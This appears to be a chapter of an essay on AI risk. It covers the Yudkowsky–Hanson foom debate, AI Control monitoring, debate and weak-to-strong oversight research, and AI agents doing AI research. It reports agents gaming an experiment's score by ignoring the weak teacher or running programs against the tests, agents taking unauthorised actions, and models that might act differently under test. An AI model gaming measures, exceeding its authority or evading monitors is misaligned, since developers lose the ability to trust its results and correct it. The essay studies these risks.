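Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. He also admitted he had not predicted AlphaGo's success and lost money betting against it.

Hanson replied that success in one domain is little evidence about a system that would have to outgrow the rest of the world across the whole range of economic tasks. Computer scientists had long used simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was another such tool, and he saw no reason to think it was the last one needed. Most software solves problems by combining such tools in complicated ways, so a team that discovered a new one would gain only a limited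 lead.

The main question is whether a few simple methods are enough for nearly all tasks or each domain needs a large amount of its own detail. Go is a poor test because the rules determine everything a player could learn about the game. Yudkowsky contrasted three days of training with centuries of human play, but AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in those three days. Someone who played five games a day would need almost 2,700 years to play that many. The program learned fast because a computer can play fast, and that speed doesn't help in domains where results come slowly.

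Yudkowsky suggested that defenders of Hanson's view would next argue that the real world contains many facts that even a very fast thinker would find hard to learn, and that an AI could not quickly absorb them from people. He called this a "world-wrecking assumption", meaning that the world would end if people relied on it and it was false.

Language models have since absorbed a great deal of what people know, and they use one fairly simple architecture for chemistry, law and programming, which supports Yudkowsky's view. Hanson had admired Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, much as the builders of expert systems had done for medicine. That approach did not lead to general AI. Hanson also wrote in 2017 that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which now looks much too slow.

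However, these models learned from human text. The broadest systems depend on human knowledge more than almost any before them, even though AlphaGo Zero's success without it was supposed to show that such knowledge mattered little. Their progress has also required enormous computing power, the importance of which Yudkowsky had played down in the debate. For reasons like these, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the two men's predictions, concludes that Hanson "probably does a little better". Several readers disagreed in the comments, partly because many of the predictions were too vague to score.

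So far, no system has pulled far ahead of all the others. In a later post, *Foom Update*, Hanson accepted that simple architectures trained on very large data sets had performed impressively on a wide range of tasks. But he pointed out that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, and that they had done "basically zero" self-improvement. The gap between the best systems still seems small. Progress on ARC-AGI-3, for example, was very fast, but within eight months three companies had models with nearly perfect scores.

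Hanson's second observation is out of date, since AI systems now do a substantial part of the work of developing their successors. Yudkowsky later wrote that capabilities had grown faster and with less complexity than even he had argued, and that AI might therefore spend some time at interesting levels below superintelligence before any foom began. Go was too narrow to show whether general AI would arrive suddenly, but it correctly suggested that general methods could replace a lot of hand-written expertise.

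### "Grown, not crafted"

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, but they do not design what the procedure produces. The description fits research on the internals of trained networks, where even successful explanations cover only a small part of what a large model does.

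Nobody writes a large language model's parameters, but developers create much of the environment it is trained in, including the data, rewards, harnesses and tests.

Yudkowsky and Soares need further premises to get from poor understanding to loss of control. They argue that training rewards behaviour, and that many different internal goals could produce the same behaviour during training. A system may therefore end up with goals that differ from the intended ones in new situations. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sweet foods contained energy. People then invented sweeteners without energy. If a system with unintended goals became much more capable than people, they argue, it would pursue those goals successfully and its developers would not get a second chance. This argument assumes more than Wiener's, which needs only a faulty goal that people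 supplied.

People often control things they do not understand. Doctors used aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and they chose doses from experience of what it did to patients. Experience may be a less reliable guide to a capable AI model, which, unlike aspirin, may be able to recognise a test and behave differently during it. The attacks on KataGo also showed that years of good results can be a poor guide to how a system will perform against an opponent who looks for its mistakes.

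Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) that developers have far more power over a neural network than anyone has over a person or an animal. Developers can read every parameter, run the network as often as they like, and adjust it directly whenever it does something they dislike. This is true, but they can read a parameter without knowing what it does. KataGo's developers had complete access to their network, yet several attempts to train away a weakness in its play failed.

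The philosopher William MacAskill, who reviewed the book in 2025, thinks the comparison with evolution is weak because developers can examine a system, test it in unusual situations and reward it for having the right aims, while evolution could do none of this with early humans. He also objects that a system can have goals somewhat different from the intended ones without wanting to take over the world. The GPT-4o update had a goal nobody wanted, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

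In another review, Clara Collier of the magazine *Asterisk* argued that the book relies on the assumption of a sudden jump in capability but does not defend it. If AI improves gradually, developers can learn from weaker systems' failures and correct them before they become dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that methods that work on systems too weak to resist may fail on the first system strong enough to resist successfully. This is the same dispute about speed as the one with Hanson, and the evidence has not settled it.

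Some researchers look for ways to control models they do not understand. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues assumed that a capable model might be working against its developers. They had a weaker, trusted model rate the stronger model's programs for signs of sabotage, and sent the most suspicious ones for closer inspection. The approach requires no knowledge of the stronger model's goals or internal workings, but it works only as long as the weaker model and the human inspectors can still recognise suspicious programs.

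People can lose control of a system they understand poorly, though they won't necessarily. The risk grows with how much the system can do before someone checks it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions, some of which people discovered only afterwards.

### Overseeing a system that knows more

A supervisor who knows less than the system cannot grade its answers directly. This may not matter if the task has a verifier, such as a proof checker. For other tasks, the supervisor needs a method that turns a hard judgement into an easier one.

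Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one such method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less decides between them. The three researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. For example, a patient may be unable to tell whether a drug is safe for her, but she can read a line in the leaflet that one adviser points out and the other has ignored.

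Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Each question was about a story and had one correct and one incorrect answer. Two copies of a language model read the story, and each argued for a different answer over several rounds. The judges could not read the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it.

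| Judge | Accuracy without help | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 88% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Khan and colleagues also found that making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges identify the correct answer, which suggests that the debater arguing for it had an advantage.

However, the judges could have understood the text if they had been able to see it. A quotation can settle a question about a story because anyone can read it, but there may be no such quotation to settle a dispute over a new mathematical proof. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate helped weaker models judge questions about a text they could not see. On other tasks, such as mathematics and logic, it gave mixed results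 compared with letting the judge answer alone.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how well oversight would work as the gap in ability grows. They gave overseers and the systems being overseen Elo ratings, as in chess, and fitted curves to the results of four games between them. When the stronger system led by 400 points, the overseer's estimated success rate was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of deception), 10.0% in finding flaws deliberately hidden in code, and 9.4% in a war game. These rates fell further as the lead grew. The exact figures may not apply to real supervision, since they come from curves fitted to simple games, but they show how much the success of oversight depends on the task.

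Weak-to-strong training takes a different approach. The supervisor gives imperfect answers, and the developers hope that the stronger system will learn what the supervisor was aiming at without copying the mistakes. OpenAI's Collin Burns and colleagues tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small language model in the place of the human supervisor:

1. Train a weak model on a task and have it label new examples. Some of its labels are wrong.
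2. Train a strong model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.
4. Compute the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

(strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model gets 60% of the answers right and the strong model gets 90% when trained on correct labels, then a strong model that gets 75% when trained on the weak model's labels has recovered half of the gap. A strong model that copied the weak model's answers exactly, including the mistakes, would recover none of it.

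Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on 22 language tasks using labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, which was four years older. GPT-4 typically recovered about a quarter of the gap between the weaker model's performance and what GPT-4 could achieve with correct labels. Adding a term to the loss that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers, even where they differed from the labels, raised the typical recovery to nearly 80%. GPT-4 could answer correctly where the labels were wrong because it had already learned a great deal about the tasks in pretraining and needed the labels mainly to identify which question to answer.

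The method did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, where simple training on weak labels recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues also warn that the set-up may be too easy. The strong models had read human text about tasks like these, but there may be no such text about tasks that no human can do. A very capable model might also easily learn to imitate human mistakes, because it has learned so much about how people write and think. It could then learn to give the answer its supervisor expects instead of the true one.

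### AI systems that do AI research

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents worked on weak-to-strong training. Two human researchers had spent seven days trying the most promising methods on a pair of small open models and had recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days. They shared their findings and could submit each idea to a server for a score. They recovered 97% of the gap after about 800 hours of combined work, which cost around $18,000.

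The agents' best method also worked on new data, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real training system. Some agents had also found shortcuts that raised the score without helping anyone supervise a stronger system. In mathematics, one agent ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose the most common answer, because that answer was usually correct. Another ran programs against the tests to see which were right.

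Anthropic's researchers excluded these results because they knew what the score was meant to measure. Someone who knew only that a higher score was better could have accepted them. The experiment spared people most of the work of thinking up and testing methods, but they still had to choose a meaningful measure, recognise when a result exploited it, and check whether the result held outside the experiment.

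The same questions arise on a larger scale inside Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work Claude led. The figure is not an independent measurement, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The figure also doesn't show how much faster research has become. Suppose it measured working time, and Claude did its 26% instantly while everything else took as long as before. Research would then take 74% of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. It would be ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. A steady rise in the share of automated work could therefore produce a late and fairly sudden acceleration, as Yudkowsky would expect. But experiments also need time and computing power, and Hanson's side can argue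 that this would limit the acceleration.

AI research differs from chess or medicine because the developers are themselves experts in the domain, so they are well placed to judge the results, at least for now. They need to check the conclusions as well as whether the code runs. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested handled the engineering but drew conclusions that their evidence did not support. Developers who delegate research still need to know which questions matter, what evidence would answer them, and which weaknesses a good score can hide.

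They also need time to look. Suppose agents run 200 experiments a day and a researcher needs half an hour to examine one properly. Examining them all would take 100 hours a day, or more than 12 people working full time. If the company examines a random 5%, it has only a 5% chance of catching a flaw that affects a single experiment. For a flaw that affects 20 of them, the chance rises to about

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

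Random checks can reveal a repeated problem but usually miss a rare one. Automatic reviewers can examine far more, but developers then have to know how reliable those reviewers are. If the reviewers are copies of the same model, they may share its blind spots, as both sides did when KataGo trained against itself.

Wiener expected that for a long time there would be some level at which the human brain remained better than the machine, even if this level kept moving upwards. In checkers, Samuel left the choice of moves to his program and chose the features and learning rule himself. Today's developers can also leave the learning rule to a machine, and increasingly the experiments that test it. They could then lose their understanding of the training procedure, which has been the part of a learning system they understood best. If an AI system designs the next procedure and nobody studies it,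 the developers will not even know how their system learned.
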